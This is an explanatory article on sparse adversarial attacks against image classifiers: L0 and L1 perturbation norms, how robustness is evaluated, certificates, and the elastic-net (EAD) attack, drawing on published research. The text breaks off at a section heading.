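# Sparse adversarial attacks and the L0 and L1 threat models: how perturbation norms change what an attacker can do

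## What an adversarial perturbation is and how its size is measured

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes a machine-learning model give the wrong answer. Most research on such attacks concerns image classifiers, usually neural networks that assign a picture one label from a fixed list. For example, an attacker might alter a photograph of a cat so slightly that a person still sees a cat, but the network labels it "dog". Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in image classifiers in 2013, but according to Croce and Hein's *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019), people working on email spam filters had already discussed the problem.

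The perturbation is the difference between the altered input and the original. The changes an attacker can make depend on what counts as a small perturbation. An attacker might shift every pixel by an amount too small to see. A sparse attack instead changes very few pixels, each by as much as the attacker likes. The result is often visible as stray dots of the wrong colour on an otherwise untouched picture.

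Changes of this kind also occur outside the laboratory. Croce and Hein mention faulty pixels, a sticker on a refrigerator and dirt on a windshield. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, add broken pixels in LED screens and stickers on road signs. According to Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse-RS*, the nature of the data limits attackers to sparse changes in malware detection and language processing, because a disguised virus must still work as a virus and a text with more than a few replaced words no longer has the same meaning. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) describes one attack that searches for a small portion of a file's features to alter. These cases fit the theory only loosely, however. A sticker covers one connected patch, while the standard sparse attacker may scatter changes anywhere in the image. *STROKE* (2026), a paper on attacks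 built from simple shapes, also makes this distinction.

### Scores, the margin and the box

A classifier computes one number, a score, for every possible label and answers with the label that has the highest score. Researchers call the raw scores logits; a further step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities. Suppose a network gives a picture of a cat 5.0 for "cat", 3.2 for "dog" and 0.4 for "ship". The margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest other score, here 5.0 − 3.2 = 1.8. Writing f_j(x) for the score of label j on input x, and y for the correct label:

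margin(x) = f_y(x) − max f_j(x), taken over all labels j other than y

The attack succeeds when the margin falls below zero, and the altered input is then an adversarial example. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a study of sparse attacks, uses this test. Lowering the margin from 1.8 to 0.3 is progress even though the attack has not yet succeeded, and many attacks use such decreases to guide their search.

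The altered input must also be valid. Programs usually rescale colour values to lie between 0 and 1, a range called the box, so a value of 0.9 can rise by only 0.1 but can fall by 0.9. The box is often the only limit on how much a sparse attacker can change a chosen pixel. Image files restrict the values further because they store each colour as a whole number from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, rounded their altered images to these levels before counting an attack as successful, which most earlier work had not done.

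### One perturbation, four sizes

If an attacker changes the four-number input (0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.4) to (0.8, 0.9, 0.3, 0.7), the perturbation is (0.6, 0, −0.2, 0.3). Researchers commonly measure its size in four ways.

| Measure | Rule | Size here |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | count the changed entries | 3 |
| L1 | add up the absolute changes | 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.1 |
| L2 | square the changes, add them, take the root | √0.49 = 0.7 |
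| L-infinity | take the largest single change | 0.6 |

L1 and L2 are cases of one formula, the p-norm, with p set to 1 or 2:

‖δ‖p = (|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + … + |δₙ|^p)^(1/p)

As p approaches infinity, the largest entry dominates the sum and the formula approaches L-infinity. The formula is undefined at p = 0 because the outer root has exponent 1/p. Without that root, the sum approaches the number of changed entries as p approaches zero, because each changed entry's term approaches 1 and each unchanged entry's term stays 0. This count is L0.

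That count is not a true norm, though papers call it one, because halving a perturbation must also halve its norm. Halving the example gives (0.3, 0, −0.1, 0.15), which reduces L1, L2 and L-infinity to 0.55, 0.35 and 0.3 but leaves L0 at 3.

The irregularity of L0 makes attacks harder to compute. The perturbations (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) each change one entry, but the point halfway between them, (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), changes two. If the budget, meaning the largest perturbation allowed, is one entry, an attacker can use either of the first two perturbations but no point between them. The set of allowed perturbations is therefore non-convex, which Zhong and Liu give as the reason ordinary gradient methods usually have difficulty finding strong L0 perturbations. Under L1, all three perturbations have size 1, so this difficulty disappears. L1 is the closest convex substitute for L0, but it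 does not guarantee sparsity. An L1 budget of 12 would allow an attacker to change twelve values from 0 to 1, or to change 3,072 values by about 0.004 each.

### Twenty pixels or sixty values

A pixel in a colour image has three values, for red, green and blue. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes, is 32 by 32 pixels, so it has 1,024 pixels and 3,072 values. Pixel L0 counts a pixel once if any of its three values changes, while feature L0 counts each changed value separately. Changing 20 pixels can therefore change 60 values, and an attacker with a feature L0 budget of 20 can change all three values in at most six pixels.

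Some papers measure L0 size by counting changed pixels, and others count changed colour values. Carlini and Wagner count pixels and doubt that an attacker confined to single colour channels is meaningful, although they count colour values when comparing their attack with an older one that did so. Croce and colleagues say the two threat models are not directly comparable. They ran a random-search attack with a budget of 24 on a CIFAR-10 network that already had some training against L1 attacks. The network's error rate was 81.0% when the budget was in pixels and 38.3% when it was in colour values, so an L0 budget is of little use unless its unit is stated.

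### What the attacker knows and wants

A threat model states which perturbations the attacker may use and what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has the network and can compute its gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each input value would change the scores. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be the full scores or just the winning label. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) gave an early ranking of attackers by what they know, from one with the training data and the whole network down to one with only some pairs of inputs and outputs. *STROKE* notes that the number of queries is often the main constraint for black-box attackers.

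An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack must produce a particular one, such as "ship". Targeted attacks are harder to carry out and easier to defend against, because the defender has to rule out only the target label rather than every wrong one.

There are also two ways to pose the attacker's problem. The attacker can look for the smallest perturbation that makes the margin negative, which gives a distance for each image, perhaps 7 pixels for one and 31 for another. Or the attacker can fix a budget in advance and push the margin as low as possible within it, which shows whether the attack succeeds on each image.

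In principle, the smallest distances found for each image also show how many images can be attacked within any given budget, since we can count the distances that fall within it. In practice, this can overestimate the model's robustness, because a search that ends at 31 pixels does not rule out a successful 20-pixel perturbation. Trimming the larger perturbation to fit the budget does not solve the problem. Zhong and Liu report that SparseFool and GreedyFool, two sparse attacks without a strict L0 limit, become drastically weaker when their perturbations are trimmed this way.

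### Projected gradient descent, adversarial training and gradient masking

The most commonly used fixed-budget attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) established as a standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. PGD starts from a random point within the budget and computes the gradient of the loss, a number that rises as the classifier does worse. It then takes a step that should increase the loss, moves the result back to the nearest allowed point, and repeats. Under L-infinity, moving back means trimming every change that is too large. Under L0, it means restoring all but a few pixels to their original values, which can undo most of the step. Croce and colleagues observe that PGD gives accurate estimates for L-infinity and L2 but not for L0.

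Mądry and colleagues also used PGD for defence. Adversarial training runs an attack during training and teaches the model on the attacked inputs. With θ for the model's parameters, the goal is

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over allowed δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where the attack handles the inner maximum and ordinary training the outer minimum. In 2017 this gave a CIFAR-10 network that still classified 46% of test images correctly under their strongest L-infinity attack. The method has lasted: *STROKE*, from October 2026, still lists it among the most widely used defences.

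Many other defences have turned out to rest on gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead attacks so that they miss adversarial examples that exist, making the model look more robust than it is. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of these completely and one partially. The warning signs they listed include a black-box attack beating a white-box one, since the white-box attacker has strictly more information, and an attack with an unlimited budget still failing on some images. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) makes a similar check by comparing PGD with an attack that needs no gradients, and reports masking in one of the model types it covers.

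The error can be large. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, studied a defence that classified 62% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under a respected off-the-shelf L-infinity attack. They built their perturbations on a copy of the model without the component that spoiled the gradients, averaged out the model's randomness, and then applied the perturbations to the real model, which reduced its accuracy to 11%.

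### What an attack proves and what a certificate proves

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attack, so it depends on the attack as well as the model. In the case that Zhang and colleagues studied, the same model had a robust accuracy of 62% under one attack and 11% under another. A successful attack proves that the model fails on that input, but a failed attack proves very little because a better one may exist. Mądry and colleagues concede that one can never be certain of having found the worst perturbation. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure.

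A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction for a given input. Certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy, while attacks give an upper bound. Some certificates, such as those from randomised ablation, carry a small stated chance of error. Randomised ablation classifies many copies of an image, each with most pixels hidden at random, and takes the majority vote. If an attack leaves 60 of 100 images correctly classified, and certificates cover 35 correctly classified images, the model's true robust accuracy on those 100 images is between 35% and 60%. The gap between the two bounds can stay wide for a long time. Carlini and Wagner noted in 2016 that proofs are much harder to carry out than attacks, and that a weak attack may give an upper bound too loose to be useful.

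An attack's reported successes also need checking. The first version of the report by Zhang and colleagues had a bug that made the perturbations ten times larger than the budget, so its successes did not show that the defence could be broken within that budget. For the corrected version, they saved the final images to disk and used a separate program to test them against the original defence.

### The first L0 attacks

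Papernot and colleagues published the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) in 2015. It computes how each input value affects each output, changes the pair of pixels that best raises the target label's output while lowering the others, and repeats. On MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, it reached its target 97.10% of the time and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 of 784. Carlini and Wagner's 2016 attack starts with every pixel open to change. It finds an adversarial example with a small L2 size, freezes the pixel that contributes least to it, and repeats until it can no longer find an adversarial example. For randomly chosen targets on MNIST, it changed 16 pixels on average, compared with 45 and 56 for two versions of JSMA. It also worked on ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs, where JSMA's search over pairs required too much computation.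 *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) changes a single pixel and uses only the model's output probabilities. The method keeps 400 candidates, each with a position and a colour for the pixel, and combines them over up to 100 rounds, replacing worse candidates with better ones. Its reported success rate of 68.36% comes from a version of CIFAR-10 whose images already contained unknown alterations, some of them bad pixels. On the original CIFAR-10, in a more restricted setting, the attack fooled three networks on 22.60% to 35.20% of images. All three methods are now mainly of historical interest. By November 2026, the standard test for a fixed limit on changed pixels was sparse-AutoAttack, a combination of newer attacks, and *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* had matched or beaten it on most models with a single attack.

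## Choosing a norm and a budget: what each one lets the attacker do

A robust accuracy of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing the norm and the budget, because each norm lets the attacker distribute the perturbation differently. The effect on a model is easiest to see in a linear classifier, where the worst perturbation has an exact formula.

### The worst perturbation of a linear classifier

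A linear classifier computes each score as a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The margin between the correct label and one rival is then a weighted sum too:

margin(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here wᵢ is the correct label's weight on input i minus the rival's weight. A perturbation δ changes the margin by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ, so the attacker moves each input i against the sign of wᵢ. How far each one should move depends on the norm.

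Under an L-infinity budget ε, every input can move by ε at no cost to the others, and the margin drops by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Under L1 the inputs share the budget. A unit of change spent on input i lowers the margin by |wᵢ|, so the attacker does best to spend everything on the largest weight, for a drop of ε times that weight. Under L2 the best perturbation is proportional to the weights, and the drop is ε times their Euclidean length. All three results are cases of one rule:

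greatest drop = ε · ‖w‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The q-norm is called the dual of the p-norm. L1 and L-infinity are each other's duals, and L2 is its own.

L0 has no dual in this sense, and an L0 attacker could lower the margin without limit if there were no box. Inside the box, changing input i can lower the margin by at most |wᵢ| times its room, the distance it can move in the harmful direction before reaching the edge of the box. With k changes, the largest possible drop is the sum of the k largest individual drops. The box also limits the L1 attacker, who must move on to the input with the next-largest |wᵢ| when the current one has no room left.

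Suppose we have two linear models for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 colour values each. Model A has a weight of 0.01 on every value. Model B has a weight of 1.024 on the 30 values that make up ten pixels, and zero on the rest. The absolute weights add up to 30.72 in both models. We also assume that every value can move by 1 in the harmful direction.

| Budget | Greatest drop in margin | Model A | Model B |
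|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity 8/255 | 8/255 × sum of absolute weights | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| L2 0.5 | 0.5 × Euclidean length of the weights | 0.28 | 2.80 |
| L1 12 | 12 × largest absolute weight | 0.12 | 12.3 |
| L0 20 pixels | sum of the 20 largest pixel contributions | 0.6 | 30.7 |

If both models give an image a margin of 1, an L-infinity test doesn't distinguish them, because each still classifies the image correctly with a margin of 0.04 left. The L1 attacker barely lowers model A's margin but makes model B fail by changing twelve of its thirty important values by 1 each. Changing a single pixel is enough to make model B fail, since it lowers the margin by 3.07, while the attacker would need to change 34 pixels to make model A fail.

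Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, measured how even a model's weights are by dividing the sum of the absolute weights by the number of inputs times the largest absolute weight. Model A scores 1, the maximum, and model B scores about 0.01. They also drew on a result from robust optimisation that, under mild assumptions, training a support vector machine (a standard linear classifier) with a penalty on one norm of its weights is equivalent to training it against the worst perturbations in the dual norm. A defender who expects an L1 attacker should therefore penalise the largest absolute weight, which pushes the weights towards equal size. Penalising the sum of the absolute weights instead defends against an L-infinity attacker and produces models like B, with most weights at zero.

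The experiments used a spam filter that recorded the presence or absence of 200 words, and a detector of malicious PDF files that counted 114 keywords. As the attacker changed more features, performance declined most gradually for the classifier with a penalty on its largest weight. Sparse weights save memory and computing time, so a designer may have to give up some of that saving for security.

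For a neural network, the gradient of the margin can replace the weights in the linear formula, but this approximation is good only close to the original input. It may still be accurate for a change of 8/255, but it usually isn't when a pixel goes from black to white, so the formula is much less reliable for L0 attacks on networks than for small L-infinity attacks.

### When resisting one norm means failing another

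Models A and B tie under L-infinity, but *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves that for some data no classifier can resist both L-infinity and L1 attackers. The paper uses artificial data with two labels, +1 and −1. One strong feature equals the label most of the time. Each of d weak features equals η times the label plus zero-mean random noise with standard deviation 1, where η is proportional to 1/√d.

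If d = 10,000 and η = 0.02, the sum of the weak features averages 200 for one label and −200 for the other, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign identifies the label about 98% of the time. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can move that sum by only 2, while an L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.04 can move it by 400, enough to shift its average from 200 to −200. The L1 attacker can instead flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, which the L-infinity attacker can't do because it can change that feature by only 0.04.

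Combining the strong and weak features does not help. Suppose the L1 attacker takes an input with label +1 and flips its strong feature, while the L-infinity attacker takes an input with label −1 and raises all its weak features by 0.04. The two attacked inputs follow the same distribution, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The error rate averaged over the two attacks is therefore at least one half, as Tramèr and Boneh proved, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

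Real photographs are far less tidy than these distributions, and the paper cautions that the distributions are not necessarily evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. The theorem does show that robustness in one norm does not, in general, imply robustness in another. How trained networks behave across norms has to be measured, and a later section covers this.

### What the usual budgets allow in other norms

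Researchers commonly test CIFAR-10 models with budgets of 8/255 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) uses these values. Each budget is in its own unit, so one way to compare them is to calculate how large a perturbation each allows in the other norms.

| Budget | Most values changed | Largest L1 | Largest L2 | Largest L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity 8/255 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
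| L2 0.5 | 3,072 | 27.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L1 12 | 3,072 | 12 | 3.46 | 1 |
| L0 20 pixels | 60 | 60 | 7.75 | 1 |

These budgets have no single ranking from weak to strong. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L1 size of 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96, which is eight times the usual L1 budget of 12. But an attacker with that L1 budget can change twelve values by 1 each, which gives an L2 size of √12, or about 3.46, twice the L2 size of changing every value by 8/255.

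The box matters a great deal in the L1 row. Without it, an attacker could move one value by 12, for an L2 size of 12, but the result would not be a valid colour. Croce and Hein point out that the real threat model is the part of the L1 ball inside the box, and that the box makes more difference for L1 than for L2 or L-infinity because the usual L1 budget is much larger. The figures of 3.46 and 7.75 also assume that enough values start at 0 or 1. In a uniformly mid-grey image, every value can move by only 0.5, so the L1 attacker must spread the budget over at least 24 values and reaches an L2 size of at most 2.45.

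Guarantees convert in the opposite direction and become much weaker. A certificate for L-infinity 8/255 covers L1 or L2 perturbations only up to a size of 0.031. A certificate for L2 0.5 covers L1 perturbations up to 0.5 and L-infinity perturbations up to about 2.3/255. Neither rules out an attack that changes a single colour value from 0 to 1. A certificate for L1 12 is stronger against sparse attacks. It covers every change to twelve values, or to four whole pixels, because no value can change by more than 1. But it covers L-infinity perturbations only up to about 1/255, and it falls far short of covering every change to twenty pixels.

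### The convex hull of an L0 ball

This link between L1 and L0 can be made exact. The L0 ball, the set of images within an L0 budget, is not convex. Its convex hull is the smallest convex set that contains it, and consists of all weighted averages of the allowed images. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) proved what this hull is in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*.

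Measure each change as a fraction of the room available in its direction. Raising a value from 0.9 to 1 counts as a full unit, while lowering it to 0.8 uses a ninth of the room and counts as only 0.11. With x for the original image, y for the altered one and t for the number of entries the attacker may change, the theorem states:

convex hull of the L0 ball = all y in the box with Σᵢ |yᵢ − xᵢ| / roomᵢ ≤ t

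The condition on the sum describes a shape like an L1 ball, stretched differently along each direction. The hull is the part of that shape inside the box.

An image with at most t changed entries has a sum of at most t, since each fraction is at most 1. The set on the right is convex, so it contains the hull. For the converse, call a point of that set a corner if it does not lie midway between two other points of the set. Suppose a corner had an entry moved by only part of its room. If the sum were below t, that entry could shift slightly either way, so the point would lie midway between two others. If the sum were exactly t, a whole number, a second entry would also have to be partly moved. One could then grow while the other shrank, or the reverse, so the point would again lie midway between two others. Each entry of a corner is therefore either unchanged or moved all the way, and at most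 t entries have moved, so every corner belongs to the L0 ball. A closed, bounded convex set is the hull of its corners, so the hull of the L0 ball contains the whole set.

The two balls can be drawn for three inputs that each range from −1 to 1, with the original at (0, 0, 0) and an attacker who can change up to two inputs. The L0 ball is then three flat squares that cross at the centre of a cube. The squares' corners, such as (1, 1, 0), are the midpoints of the cube's twelve edges. The smallest convex solid containing the squares is the cube with its eight corners cut off. The L1 ball of radius 2 is an octahedron whose tips, such as (2, 0, 0), lie outside the cube, and the part inside the cube is this same solid. The slice below shows the face of the cube where the attacker has already raised the third input to 1.

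```
second input
  +1     .   .   X   .   .
         .   o   X   o   .
   0     X   X   X   X   X
         .   o   X   o   .
  -1     .   .   X   .   .
```

        -1       0      +1    first input

X  inside the L0 ball: at most one more input changed
o  added by the convex hull
.  outside both
```

For pixel L0, the formula takes the largest of the three channels' fractions in each pixel and sums these values over all pixels. An ordinary L1 budget counts the change in each channel separately, so it matches feature L0 more closely than pixel L0.

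### What the theorem implies for L1 as a substitute

How well a plain L1 budget matches the hull depends on the image. If every colour value is 0 or 1, an L1 budget of 12 inside the box is exactly the hull for 12 changed values. In a uniformly mid-grey image, the same budget is the hull for 24 changed values. Ordinary photographs lie between these cases. Most of their values can move further in one direction than the other, so no plain L1 budget reproduces the hull exactly.

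The box cannot be left out either, although a comparison of volumes might suggest otherwise. For k inputs, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen give these formulas:

volume of the L1-like shape = volume of the box × tᵏ / k!

volume of the hull = volume of the L1-like shape × Σ (−1)ʳ C(k, r) (1 − r/t)ᵏ, for r from 0 to t − 1

C(k, r) is the number of ways to choose r inputs out of k. With three inputs, the box has a volume of 8, the untrimmed L1 ball 10.67 and the hull 6.67, so the L1 ball is 60% larger than the hull. With 20 inputs and the same t of 2, the L1 ball is only about 0.002% larger than the hull, while the box has more than two trillion times the hull's volume. The L1 ball's relative excess falls exponentially towards zero as the number of inputs grows.

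Volume is a poor guide here because a linear function reaches its extremes at the tips of the shape, which contain almost none of the volume. If the three inputs have weights of 5, 1 and 1, an attacker who may change two of them by up to 1 each can lower the margin by 6. The hull gives the same answer, since a linear function has the same extremes on a set and on its hull. The untrimmed L1 ball gives 10, because it includes moving the first input by 2, which the attacker can't do. The whole cube gives 7. Programs that prove L0 robustness by bounding linear functions can therefore get tighter bounds by using the hull itself.

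Because neural networks are not linear, the hull can overstate what a sparse attacker can do to them. With t = 20, it includes images in which all 3,072 values have moved about 0.7% of the way to their limits, whereas the L0 attacker can change only 20 values. A model that withstands every attack in the hull also withstands the L0 attacker, but an attack that succeeds inside the hull may not be sparse.

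Recent experiments suggest that many L1 attacks don't need large changes to individual colour values. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat kept the L1 budget fixed and capped the change to any one value. They ran three L1 attacks on ordinarily trained CIFAR and ImageNet models, in 18 combinations. With caps of 32/255 or less, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their uncapped success. The largest single change fell by a median of 80%, and the effective number of changed values nearly tripled. However, the cap had to be applied throughout the search. For one attack on CIFAR-10, the success rate was 92.2% when searching under the cap, but 46.7% when a finished perturbation was clipped to it.

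The result does not carry over to every model. On two networks with L-infinity adversarial training, one of the attacks lost more than 5% of its success under every cap that Shirian and colleagues tried, possibly because this training removes the weakness to small, widespread changes but not the weakness to concentrated ones.

In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) varied p from 1 to 2 and measured how unevenly the perturbations were spread across the image. Surprisingly, both of their measures peaked near p = 1.3 rather than at p = 1. They attribute this mainly to having used a different attack algorithm at p = 1 than at higher values. On adversarially trained models, successful attacks with p near 1 changed almost the whole image, so an L0 attack is a better test of robustness to few-pixel changes.

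### Choosing for a real application

The norm should reflect which changes are hard for the attacker. A spammer who must keep a message readable wants to replace as few words as possible, so counting changes is realistic. If the filter records each word only as present or absent, every change has size 1, and the L0 and L1 distances are equal. In a PDF file, an attacker can easily add keywords, but removing them may break the file. When Demontis and colleagues attacked their PDF detector, they therefore allowed only increases and limited each keyword count to the highest in their training data. This made their evenness measure less reliable, because it relies on the assumption that counts can also decrease.

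An L0 budget should count whatever the attacker alters in one action as one change. A dead pixel or a dot of paint affects all three colour channels, so pixel L0 fits these cases better than feature L0. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen make the same point about text, where replacing a word is one change even though a program may represent that word by many numbers.

The budget is harder to justify than the norm. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, recommends making the budget as large as possible without changing an input's true class. That tests the model on the widest range of inputs with a known answer, but it may allow larger changes than an attacker could make unnoticed. Duhme and colleagues instead set each budget at the size that cut a model's accuracy to a third of its normal level. This makes perturbations comparable across norms, but it cannot show which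 norm's attacks a model resists best, because every budget is chosen to cause the same loss of accuracy.

In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) chose budgets for a particular use. Their attacker takes over a ballot printer and adds faint marks to empty bubbles so that a classifier reads them as votes. They printed attacked bubbles at several budgets in each norm, and six election-security experts voted on which would escape notice. For these greyscale images of 40 by 50 pixels, the panel settled on 16/255 for L-infinity, 2 for L2, 20 for L1 and a single pixel for L0. When the attack also limited each change to 64/255, the panel accepted 20 pixels. Visibility on these ballots depended on the size of each change as well as the number of changed pixels, which is all that L0 measures.

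Kamal and colleagues then attacked four classifiers, both digitally and after printing and scanning. On VGG-16, the L-infinity attack reduced accuracy to 0% digitally, but accuracy was 100% after printing, scanning and a noise-removal step. The L1 attack left accuracy at 50% digitally and 71% on paper. L1 was the strongest attack on paper for three of the four classifiers, though one of these still had 97% accuracy. The one-pixel attack had no effect on paper, but this result applies only to a one-pixel budget, and the L1 budget of 20 allowed up to twenty times as much total change. Evaluators can avoid mistaking a difference in budget for a difference between norms by reporting results at several budgets.

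A real attacker need not keep to one norm, so the safest measure counts an image as robust only if it survives every attack considered. For linear classifiers, Tramèr and Boneh proved that splitting the budget between two of these norms gives the attacker no advantage over choosing the better one for each input, because the mixture lowers the classifier's score by a weighted average of the two separate drops. This result fails when the attacker can also rotate or shift the image. They proved that combining such movements with L-infinity noise can be stronger than using either alone.

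### The objection to norms

Many researchers doubt that any of these norms measures the right thing. One complaint is that the norms don't match human perception. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that a slight shift or rotation is almost invisible but very large in these norms, while a small perturbation that removes an important edge can change what people see. For instance, shifting a fine black-and-white checkerboard by one pixel changes every value by 1, the largest possible change in any norm.

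An L-infinity budget cannot always separate harmless perturbations from those that change what the picture shows. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) compares perturbations of both kinds that have equal L-infinity size. If the budget is large enough to include those that change what the picture shows, a classifier that never changes its answer within that budget must be wrong on some images. A smaller budget leaves out harmless perturbations that the classifier should withstand.

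One alternative is to measure distance with another neural network. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses LPIPS, which compares a network's internal responses to two images and correlates well with human judgements of similarity. Perturbations with the same L1 budget can have very different LPIPS distances. On one ImageNet model, Shirian and colleagues found that capping the change to each value lowered the median LPIPS distance by about 68% for one L1 attack and 38% for another, with the L1 budget unchanged. But *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions* points out that all such learned distances are open to adversarial attack, whereas a pixel count is crude but can't be fooled.

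The more serious complaint is that real attackers often don't need to hide their changes. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sorts attackers by what they must preserve. Some can make only changes that no one could detect. Others need only keep the content recognisable, avoid suspicion or deliver a working payload such as malware, and some face no limits at all. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen to evade automatic detection, and viewers will tolerate this because they want to see the fight, so a defence against perturbations of 8/255 is irrelevant to that attacker. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that most papers on defences studied abstract games unrelated to any specific security concern.

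*Defense Against the Dark Arts* largely concedes the point. It calls norm-limited attacks a toy game, useful for basic research because the rules are clear and the defender finds it extremely hard to win, but warns against treating them as models of real security. This limited defence seems right, because a network that misreads a photograph after three pixels change has a fault worth studying, whether or not anyone would exploit it that way.

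Sparse norms are somewhat easier to justify than L-infinity when the number of changes is the attacker's real constraint. Gilmer and colleagues exempt earlier work on spam from their criticism because it gave a realistic justification for its L0 limit. The case is weaker for photographs, since scattered bright dots are often easy to see and a sticker covers far more than twenty pixels. An evaluator can fairly report that an image classifier withstood a given attack on up to twenty pixels, but calling the classifier secure would require evidence about what its actual attackers can do.

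## Finding the smallest L1 perturbation: the elastic-net attack

An evaluator using L1 may want to know the smallest perturbation that fools the model on each image. *EAD* ("elastic-net attacks to deep neural networks"; Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) proposed one of the first attacks designed to find it. The attack keeps the perturbation small by using an elastic net, a penalty from statistics that adds an L1 term to a squared L2 term.

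### The objective

With x for the original image, δ for the perturbation and t for the label the attacker wants, EAD solves this problem:

minimise c · loss(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², with x + δ inside the box

loss(x + δ) = the larger of (highest other score − score of t) and −κ

For the picture of a cat that scored 5.0 for "cat" and 3.2 for "dog", the loss towards "dog" starts at 1.8. The confidence parameter κ sets how far "dog" must lead before the loss stops falling. With κ = 0, the loss reaches its minimum as soon as "dog" ties with "cat", and after that the attack can improve its objective only by making the perturbation smaller. With κ = 5, the loss keeps falling until "dog" leads by 5. In an untargeted attack, the loss is the margin, with the same minimum of −κ.

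The constant c balances fooling the model against keeping the perturbation small, and β sets the weight of the L1 term. If β = 0, the problem becomes the L2 attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2016.

The L1 term produces sparse perturbations because it penalises small changes at the same rate as large ones. A squared term hardly penalises small changes, because undoing a change of 0.01 reduces the penalty by only 0.0001. With the L2 term alone, an attack therefore tends to leave many slight changes across the image.

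### Why the tanh substitution fails

Carlini and Wagner kept each value inside the box by writing it as (1 + tanh w)/2, which always lies between 0 and 1, so a standard optimiser can choose w freely. When Chen and colleagues added the L1 term to this method, β made almost no difference. On MNIST, raising β from 0 to 0.01 moved the average L1 size only from 22.5 to 22.3, while their own algorithm reduced it from 22.6 to 13.6. Switching to other optimisers did not help.

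They blame the L1 term's corner at zero. The slope is β on one side and −β on the other, so an ordinary gradient method tends to step back and forth across zero without landing on it, and pixels that should return to their original values keep small changes. The tanh inside the L1 term also rules out the simple formula that EAD uses instead.

### Shrinking and thresholding

EAD uses the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA), which treats the L1 term separately from the rest. Each iteration begins with an ordinary gradient step on the other two terms, c · loss + ‖δ‖₂². A threshold step then deals with the L1 term and the box. If a value was x in the original image and is z after the gradient step, the threshold step replaces z as follows:

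if z − x > β, the new value is z − β, or 1 if that is smaller

if z − x < −β, the new value is z + β, or 0 if that is larger

otherwise, the new value is x

Here is the step for four values with β = 0.05, which is larger than usual so that the effect is easy to see.

| Original value | After gradient step | Change | After threshold step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.62 | +0.12 | 0.57 |
| 0.50 | 0.53 | +0.03 | 0.50 |
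| 0.30 | 0.18 | −0.12 | 0.23 |
| 0.95 | 1.20 | +0.25 | 1.00 |

The L1 size falls from 0.52 to 0.19, and the second value returns exactly to its original level. The formula gives the exact v inside the box that minimises ½(v − z)² + β|v − x|. For the second value, this expression equals 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0015 at 0.53 but only ½ × 0.03² = 0.00045 at 0.50.

In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues set β to 0.001 and started with a step size of 0.01. At first, an unchanged value therefore stays exactly as it was unless its gradient is larger than 0.001/0.01 = 0.1.

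This calculation also reveals a problem with the comparison against tanh. Standard ISTA uses a threshold of β times the step size, but the published algorithm uses β itself, so the L1 term effectively has a weight of β divided by the step size, at least 100 times its weight in the stated objective. The tanh version did not get this extra weight. On MNIST with β = 0.001, its L1 term was about 0.02 and its squared L2 term about 3.9, so the L1 term could hardly have mattered under any optimiser. On CIFAR-10 with β = 0.01, where the two terms were similar in size, the tanh version did reduce the average L1 size, from 13.6 to 11.5. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the tanh version's failure was caused by the corner at zero, although the corner is a real difficulty.

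### Acceleration, the search over c and the final choice

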